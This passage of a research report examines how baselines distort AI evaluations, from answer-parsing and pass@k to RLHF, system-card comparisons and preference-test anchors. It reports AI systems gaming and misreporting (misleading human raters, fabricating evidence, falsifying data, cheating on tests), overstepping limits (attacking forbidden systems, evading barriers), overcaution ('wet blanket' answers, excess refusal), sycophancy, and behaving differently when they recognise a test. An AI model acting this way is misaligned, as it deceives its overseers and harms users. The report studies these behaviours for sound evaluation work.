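| Only in a box (two extractors) | +30.6 |
| In a box or a clearly stated answer (Lyu's) | +9.8 |
| In a box, then for letters in the text (Qwen2.5-Math's) | +1.0 |
| For a line starting "Answer:" (simple-evals) | −1.8 |

Even the 9.8 figure is too high, because Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found base-model answers that the fixed extractor missed, mostly options written out on their own line.

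Lyu then pooled 46 comparisons from four pairs of base and trained models on three multiple-choice tests. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The pool included only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, and including all those with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. The share was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses in place of the fixed extractor, though no person has checked those readings.

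The format share was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, because the trained models followed that request more often than the base models did.

In a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a method named DAPO, the format share was only 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the trained model rarely used a box without being asked. This pair differs from the others in size, training method and base model, so it's unclear which of these matters.

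The 82% also doesn't estimate how far published gains are inflated, because Lyu wrote the prompts and chose to apply the box-reading extractors to these tests. The team behind most of the trained models says its own evaluation script is built on Qwen2.5-Math's code, which also reads letters in the text. But the same error could arise in published results. Lyu surveyed recent model releases and found 17 results of this kind, at least 13 of which came from answers extracted from generated text.

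### Decoding settings and random seeds

The settings used to generate text can lead to a poor estimate of a base model's ability, even when the evaluator parses every answer correctly. The settings that came with URIAL improved a base model's answers even without URIAL's examples. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied such settings for nine reasoning models, changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which restricts the model to its most probable next tokens, moved accuracy by up to 8 points. Running the same test on different computers also moved it by up to 8 points.

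Chance alone had a similar effect. AIME 2024, a popular benchmark taken from a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores varied by up to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

They did this for several models that developers had trained from DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B. That baseline had already learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, so it was not a raw base model. It averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024. Open-RS3, whose developers had reported 46.7%, averaged 29.7%. The one-point difference is smaller than its standard error, about two points when calculated from the spread between runs. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, a gain too large to be explained by variation between runs.

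A temperature that suits one model may lower another's score, so Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning each model's settings separately and then keeping them fixed across tests.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

Researchers often let a model try each problem several times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its expected score on that problem is

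pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@8 of 83%. An evaluator who reported pass@8 for the trained model and pass@1 for its base would find a 63-point gain even if training had changed nothing.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes such mismatches as a recurring pattern. Another measure, avg@k, can add to the confusion. It is the average accuracy of k single attempts, so a larger k makes it more precise without raising its expected value.

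Tu and colleagues re-scored seven trained models with the same answer checker and matched limits, averaging 32 single attempts per problem. Of the 14 published scores they checked, eight were higher than the re-test and six were lower. Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 30.9% on AIME 2024, close to Hochlehnert and colleagues' figure, and STILL-3 fell from 39.3% to 31.5%. A model from Nvidia rose from 79.3% to 85.7% on another competition test. These differences show how unstable the scores are, but measuring how much the gains shrank would also require re-scoring each model's baseline.

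Tu and colleagues propose plotting both models' accuracy against k, the number of attempts, using the same settings and at least three seeds. Readers can then see whether a gain holds at every k or only at the value the developers chose.

### Output limits

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and an evaluator who sets a limit will cut some of them off. An unfinished answer normally scores zero. A model's accuracy is therefore

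pass@1 = share of attempts finished × accuracy of finished attempts

and training can raise either part.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they were trained from. Each model attempted physics and mathematics problems eight times. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy came from changes in how often the models finished within the limit. On the problems where training helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and their baselines 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the baselines reached 80% on the same problems, so their lower scores had mostly been due to the token limit rather than a lack of knowledge.

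A low token limit can also hide a gain. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B learned to reason at greater length, and with a limit of 2,000 tokens it finished 65% of its attempts, while its base model finished 98%. Yang therefore recommends comparing models at or above the limit used in training. Sixteen of the 20 models had trained at limits that their baselines rarely hit. All 16 became more accurate on the physics problems, by about three points on average, and almost none of that gain came from finishing more often.

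### Abstentions turned into guesses

Accuracy can also rise because a model says "I don't know" less often. In an invented test of 1,000 questions, a baseline model answers 600 and gets 180 right. After training, it gets the same 180 right, guesses at another 350, and gets 35 of those right. Its accuracy rises from 18% to 21.5%, but its wrong answers increase from 420 to 735.

On factual questions, Tu and colleagues separated the two effects by also measuring shared accuracy, which is accuracy on only the questions that every model in the comparison attempted.

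| Comparison | Questions not attempted | Shared accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct → RL-Reasoning-14B | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → RL-Reasoning-32B | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% |

The Qwen models answered far more questions without becoming more accurate on the shared ones, while DeepSeek-R1 improved on both counts. Reinforcement learning wasn't the only cause of the extra attempts, since versions trained only to imitate reasoning examples left about as few questions unanswered (102 and 76). Tu and colleagues counted any response without an extractable answer as not attempted, so the unanswered counts may include some answers the extractor missed.

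### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

RLVR still produces gains when measured carefully, but researchers disagree about what those gains represent. RLVR might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only draw out solutions that the base model already produces occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared base and trained models given the same number of attempts, k, at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

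Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% on average and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

The base model's correct answers don't seem to be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read its attempts at the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems, at least one attempt used sound reasoning. But a high pass@256 isn't much use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, so making a rare success reliable helps that person even if it adds no new ability.

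Plain RLVR also has an obstacle to learning new solutions. Common versions compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so if every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The best evidence that reinforcement learning can extend ability comes from experiments that avoid this obstacle.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for factory puzzles, so that no model could have seen a solution. On one family of puzzles, a post-trained 4B model solved none in 128 attempts each, and plain reinforcement learning didn't help. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before returning to all-or-nothing rewards. After about 450 further training steps with almost no success, the model abruptly learned to solve the whole family and reached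 100% on held-out puzzles. Poor parsing or too few attempts can't plausibly explain a rise from 0% to 100%. The trained models still did badly on problems that required a different kind of solution.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a teacher to overcome the obstacle. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a few worked solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the worked solutions, since the teacher supplied reasoning that the model hadn't found by itself.

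In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to early checkpoints of a 1B model, without a teacher. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on grade-school mathematics. When they applied it after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell. They concluded that fine-tuning causes the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw. That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models also went from base model to reinforcement learning without fine-tuning in between. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, where a trained model may still be ahead of its base model.

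Another disagreement is whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR can build new abilities from simpler ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had already seen some two-part examples. Without those examples, the training brought no improvement, even though the model had every separate skill.

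Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results by asking what the base model can do before training starts. If it sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution common. If it has the separate skills but never combines them, it needs help reaching a first success, such as partial credit or a few examples. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with three small models, checkpoints that had mastered every skill could still fail to improve when they never produced a full solution.

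Most released models seem to belong to the first group. Yang measured how much the 20 trained models gained on problems that their baselines had finished but got wrong all eight times, then subtracted the baselines' score on the reverse cases. The difference was at most 2.1 points on each of four problem sets. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, only five still counted as new gains after further attempts and closer reading. The baselines were already strong reasoners, so training had less to add. Current training methods for mathematics thus mostly make existing abilities reliable, but Sun and colleagues' result shows that the base model is not a fixed limit.

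### What carries over to alignment tests

A poorly measured base model can distort alignment tests in the same ways, although a program can rarely check their answers. For *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 236 open-ended questions about language and literature. The two base models scored close to zero, far below their post-trained versions. The base models were given no worked examples, and missing or unreadable outputs scored zero in the main results. The researchers also recalculated scores without those outputs for models that often failed to answer. Even so, part of the gap may be an elicitation gain that a prompt could have supplied.

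The format of an answer can affect whether a program or judge model scores it as harmful. For example, ALIGNBEAM's two scoring methods gave widely different estimates of how often a base model was safe. Lyu's remedy works here too, because an evaluator can keep both models' outputs and rescore them with a second judge.

The number of attempts matters even more for safety, because one harmful answer may be enough to cause damage. A model that answers harmfully 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is still about 10%. Training that only makes harmful answers rarer may therefore look like a complete success when the model gets a single attempt. Evaluators should give the model and its baseline the same number of attempts, and report results for several such numbers.

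Output limits can make a model look safer than it is by cutting off its answers before the harmful part. In honesty tests, "I don't know" is often the intended answer, so a model can become more accurate but less aligned. Evaluators can detect this by counting abstentions separately for both models, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.1, and by reporting accuracy on the questions both attempted.

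## Earlier versions of the same model

Developers often measure alignment gains against an earlier version of their own model. That version may be the same model just before one training step, such as RLHF, or it may be the previous release. In the first case, the two checkpoints have the same size, base model and tools, so any difference in behaviour comes from that step or from chance. The previous release may differ from the new one in size, training data and tools as well as alignment training, so the comparison can't show which change caused a difference in behaviour.

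### Approval and correctness before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models with supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF, and compared each model before and after the RLHF.

The first model answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The second wrote programs for problems from APPS, a coding benchmark. A program counted as correct only if it passed every official test (34 per problem on average). People judged the outputs without knowing which checkpoint had produced them. The 35 experienced readers who judged the passage answers had three minutes per question. The ten students who judged the programs knew Python, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

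The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards, a general one based on votes on Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one based on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest official tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
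|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Against the same baseline, RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 points across the three but barely changed correctness in any of them. The last column covers only problems that both checkpoints got wrong, so a change in which problems the model failed can't explain the rise.

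Approval can go up without better answers because it mixes two kinds of judgement. If c is the share of outputs that are correct, a the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve and f the share of wrong outputs that they approve, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

Suppose an earlier and a later version of a model each answer 50% of questions correctly, and raters approve 70% of the correct answers from both. If raters approve 40% of the earlier version's wrong answers and 60% of the later version's, overall approval rises from 55% to 65% with no gain in accuracy.

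After RLHF, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540), so they weren't making less effort.

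Wen and colleagues also trained versions that were rewarded for true correctness. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell, so an evaluator who measured only approval would have missed most of the gain. The contrast supports their view that the flawed rewards taught the models to persuade.

### A dispute over the training set-up

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and challenged the result in a post for ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training program had cut each passage, typically thousands of tokens long, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, classified 86–88% of the shortened examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could not reward a true answer over a merely plausible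 one.

The baseline, a fine-tuned checkpoint, was also weak. It answered about 52% of two-option questions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and it chose option B 88.5% of the time. Further training could hardly make the model more accurate when it had no access to the evidence.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference in correctness. In their copy of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. Something else in the original set-up, perhaps the older model, must have contributed to the decline.

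They tested one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Wen's team told them that the information was limited deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is a fair point about evaluators, but the paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't mention limiting the information. The human results still show that approval and correctness can diverge and that experienced people may not notice, but they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF causes this.

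### GPT-4o and its successors

OpenAI saw approval diverge from quality in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update had looked like an improvement before launch. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the good test and trial results. Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. The user trial also used ratings of this kind as one of its measures, so it was poorly suited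 to detecting a model that had learned to please users.

In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that gpt-5-main was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

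OpenAI used the "most recent" GPT-4o as the baseline, so the withdrawn update probably didn't inflate these figures. But it published no comparable score for that update or for older versions, so it is hard to know how unusual the baseline was. A different baseline could change the result considerably. The new model's score is 64% lower than GPT-4o's, where lower is better. If the withdrawn update had scored 0.290 and an older version 0.080 (both invented figures), the new model's score would be 82% lower than the update's and 35% lower than the older version's.

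A model with an ordinary level of sycophancy will look like a major improvement if its predecessor was unusually sycophantic. The comparison shows that sycophancy has fallen, which matters to people who used the old model, but it doesn't show that the new level is acceptable. Judging that requires a second baseline, such as several older versions, other companies' models or people asked for the same advice.

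OpenAI had also used its sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, so the result on the fixed conversations partly measures how well the model learned to optimize that score. The trials with real users are better evidence because they used new conversations.

The same card contains a clearer example of tests that resemble training. OpenAI gave its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, coding tasks it couldn't complete, broken tools and requests with missing content, and rewarded the model for admitting the problem. OpenAI then tested the model for similar failures, with the older reasoning model o3 as the baseline.

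| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

AbstentionBench is an outside benchmark that tests whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. The improvement there was much smaller than on the tests modelled on known failures, although the gaps aren't strictly comparable because the measures differ.

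A fall in sycophancy can also come with a drawback that the sycophancy score doesn't measure. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which are excessively discouraging or moralising.

### What GPT-6 Astra's card compares

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) presents Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, the baseline for most of the card's alignment tests. The size of the gain varies widely.

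| How often the model misbehaved | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a forbidden system during a hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Obeyed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with a policy on when to ask permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
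| Received a severe flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The hacking test shows how a predecessor's failures can shape a comparison. OpenAI wrote it after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which similar tasks played a central part. For the test, OpenAI chose very hard problems and planted a second route to the answer in a system the model wasn't supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol often used that route, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to match this test, so Astra's result is some evidence that its general training against cheating carried over to it.

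A test built from an older model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage. If two models each fail independently on 10% of requests, and a test includes only requests that the first model failed, the first model will fail 100% of the test and the second will fail 10%. OpenAI states that it built one of its main sets of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled poorly. It also tested factual accuracy on conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models.

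The card's jailbreak test, which uses prompts designed to get around safety training, has the same bias. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training. This tests whether Astra's resistance extends to an unfamiliar attacker, but it doesn't remove the older model's disadvantage.

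The size of the gain in the table's office rows depends on the instructions, a problem that also affects base models. Astra leads by 15.4 points without the policy on when to ask permission, but by only 5.0 points with it. Users get the policy by default, so the smaller gap better reflects what they gain by switching.

OpenAI's replay of internal coding work is the fairest of these comparisons. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks by its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn and had both models continue from there, with a language model simulating the tools. An automated monitor for misbehaviour raised 73 severe flags for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, the standard error of that 39-flag difference is about 10, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Milder flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, although Astra was flagged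 more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. The replay supports a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the first rows of the table suggest.

OpenAI also replaced some of its tests. It dropped two older tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) because recent models scored too close to the top. Later in September, it published slightly revised versions of five alignment tests. On the revised versions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attacks in the hacking test rose from 55.4% to 59.6%, and its rate of trying to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%. Astra stayed at zero on both. If a reader compares one model's score on the old version of a test with another's on the new version, part of the difference may come from the change in the test. OpenAI warns against comparing scores across system cards.

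Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The launch announcement also gave each model's highest score across all levels of reasoning effort, and customers may not use the level that produced it.

The result of even a well-run comparison depends on which predecessor the developer chooses. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behaviour overall than Mythos 5, its predecessor by name, but slightly more than Claude Opus 5, the stricter baseline.

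### When the newer model recognises the test

A model that knows it is in a test may behave differently from one that believes its actions are real. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It distorts a comparison between releases if the newer model has more of it. Let w be the share of tests that a model recognises. Then

measured rate = w × rate when aware + (1 − w) × rate when unaware

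Suppose two models misbehave 10% of the time when they don't think they are being tested, and never when they do. If the old model recognises 10% of tests and the new one recognises 50%, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 9% and 5%. The new model appears to misbehave 44% less often, but both would misbehave 10% of the time in real use if neither mistook it for a test.

Newer models often recognise tests more than earlier ones do. In OpenAI's replay, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI removed the cases where either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is good evidence that expressed awareness didn't cause the improvement. It doesn't rule out an effect from awareness that the models never wrote down, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what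 appears in its reasoning.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, saw awareness far more often. At the same reasoning setting, it appeared in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of those from GPT-5.5, an older model. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, given the awareness and only three days of testing.

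Awareness of being tested may also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and if it attacked only because it correctly thought so, the results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. OpenAI's summary of this test gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't be used to tell whether Astra improved on Sol.

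Anthropic had used a set of blackmail and murder scenarios to test earlier models, but it withheld the full results for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025). Haiku 4.5 had often recognised the scenarios as tests, and Anthropic no longer trusted them to represent real situations. Evaluators therefore lost the earlier models' results as a baseline for Haiku 4.5.

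A year later, Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its models' internals as well as their outputs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal signs of awareness appeared to affect something Claude Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct Mythos 5.2's scores for comparison with the older models.

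A small experiment shows one way to make the estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, both with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| How often the model took the shortcut | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 57% | 34% | −40% |
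| With the sentence | 53% | 7% | −87% |

The newer model cheated less with or without the sentence, but adding it more than doubled the apparent improvement. The finding is also relevant to cheema's figures, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The experiment took a couple of days and the table covers a single artificial task, so peralice calls the results tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark task with exploitable flaws, which suggests that near-perfect scores on obvious traps wouldn't carry over to normal work.

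### The score expected from ability alone

New releases are usually more capable than their predecessors, and greater ability can raise some safety scores without any better alignment. A model that knows more will repeat fewer misconceptions, for example. A capability-matched baseline is the safety score that evaluators would expect from a model's general ability alone. If S is the new model's safety score, C its ability and E(C) the average safety score of models with that ability, then

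gain beyond ability = S − E(C)

Suppose a new model scores 70% on a truthfulness test, its predecessor scored 50%, and other equally capable models average 68%. The new model scores 20 points higher than its predecessor and two points higher than the capability-matched baseline.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for this. They gathered many models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models, and used that sum as each model's capability score. They calculated how closely it correlated with the models' scores on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark ranks models much as a capability test would, and one near 0 means that it measures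 something separate.

Many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability, including TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. On tests of hazardous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe. The results also depended on the measure used. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the commonly used Brier score correlated strongly with ability because it also rewards accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone did not. Ren and colleagues argued that developers can present ordinary capability progress as safety progress, and that safety researchers should favour benchmarks that ability doesn't already predict.

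A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models tell people fewer falsehoods, users benefit whatever the cause. The correlation doesn't prove that capability produced the score. Companies often give their most capable models the most thorough safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together even if capability did nothing for safety. In that case, subtracting the score expected from capability would remove a real alignment gain. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include, and it can change as training methods change.

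Some recent releases allow a rougher check because their ability on the relevant test barely changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer about half the questions. Accuracy did not rise, so greater knowledge can't explain the fall in wrong answers.

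GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheap model, is a similar case. It scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all of OpenAI's main tests of biological capability, yet it refused 73.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater ability can't explain that difference. The older model's disadvantage on those prompts may explain part of it, and so may a general tendency to refuse that OpenAI noticed in Luna.

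On the hacking test, more capable models may behave less safely. In the revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden system in 59.6% of cases, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 19.7%. If more capable models generally attack more often, a baseline model as capable as Astra would be expected to attack more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Astra's rate of zero would be a larger improvement than the comparison with its predecessor suggests. Two models are too few to establish this trend.

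### The alignment tax

Alignment training can also make a model worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax:

alignment tax = ability score before alignment training − ability score after it

In an early example, Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They reduced the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the RLHF, and the contractors who rated the answers liked them about as much as before. Because the baseline was GPT-3, the losses reflect supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF.

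A comparison between releases can hide the alignment tax. Suppose the previous release scores 70% on a mathematics test, and the new model scores 82% before alignment training and 78% after. The tax is four points, but a table with only the two releases shows an eight-point gain.

A drop in score between releases isn't necessarily an alignment tax. GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2 on HealthBench, a test of health advice, down from 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its answers were about 45% shorter, and OpenAI attributes the drop to missing details. The shorter answers might come from alignment training or from a separate decision about style. Only a comparison with a checkpoint of GPT-6 Sol from before alignment training could show which.

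## One fixed reference model in preference tests

The number of pairs to test grows quickly as models are added to a ranking, because M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs. Five models form 10 pairs, and 22 models form 231. With 750 prompts, a full comparison of 22 models needs 173,250 verdicts. Many preference tests therefore compare every model with a single reference model, also called an anchor, which cuts the total to 15,750. The reference is the baseline for every score in the ranking, so a poor choice of reference affects every score.

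### From prompt to ranking

Two widely used tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, work this way. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of Arena-Hard. Every model answered the same 500 difficult requests from Chatbot Arena, including the reference, an early version of GPT-4. For each request, a judge model (a language model used in place of a person) compared the reference's answer with one other model's and chose one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other, with a tie in the middle.

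Judge models can favour an answer because of its position, so Li and colleagues ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. They fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the verdicts and converted each score into a win rate against the reference model. The reference always scores 50%, which placed it fourth of 36 models in April 2024. GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6%, and the small model Gemma 2B scored 3.0%.

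### Strong and weak references

Floor and ceiling effects also occur in preference tests when the reference is much stronger or weaker than the models being tested. In the invented example below, models A and B each answer 500 prompts, and a judge compares their answers with those of three possible references.

| Reference (invented figures) | A's win rate | B's win rate | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
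|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98% | 97% | 1 point | 1.0 point |
| Middling | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 3.1 points |
| Strong | 3% | 2% | 1 point | 1.0 point |

A is better than B by the same amount in every row, about 0.41 on the Bradley–Terry scale, but the difference is clear only against the middling reference. Against the weak one, both models win almost every time, so their win rates differ by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

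*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024), a paper on producing training data for assistants, had this problem with a strong reference, GPT-4 Turbo. Its models' win rates against that reference were so close together that the researchers gave them little weight. Ouyang and colleagues had avoided the problem in 2022 by using an SFT version of GPT-3 that performed near the middle of the models they compared.

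Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice matters. They took 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, and had five judge models compare every pair, which required 866,250 comparisons. For each judge, they built a full ranking from all the pairs. They then built 22 more rankings, each using only the comparisons with one reference, and measured how well each agreed with the full ranking using Kendall's tau:

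τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

A tau of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they disagree. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau ranged from .957 when Gemma 3 27B was the reference to .818 when OpenAI's o3 was. In other words, the best reference put 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order and the worst put 21. (A summary table in the same paper gives .983 and .844 for this judge, with the same gap.)

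Tau formed an inverted U when plotted against the reference model's own rank. It was highest with mid-ranked references and lowest with the strongest and weakest ones. o3 ranked first among the 22 models with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, but it was the worst reference with all five judges. Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked near the bottom, gave a tau of .827.

The pattern also appeared in a smaller test with 11 models and AlpacaEval's prompts. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best references, at .964, and the weak Falcon 40B was the worst, at .600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model AlpacaEval uses as its reference, was the second worst, at .782.

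Agreement with the full ranking doesn't guarantee agreement with people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. DeepSeek-V3's full ranking had a tau of only .495 with Chatbot Arena's, while the single-reference rankings ranged from .324 with o3 as the reference to .581 with Qwen3 32B. Using Qwen3 32B therefore matched Chatbot Arena better than comparing every pair did, but that may be partly luck, since it was the best of 22 references.

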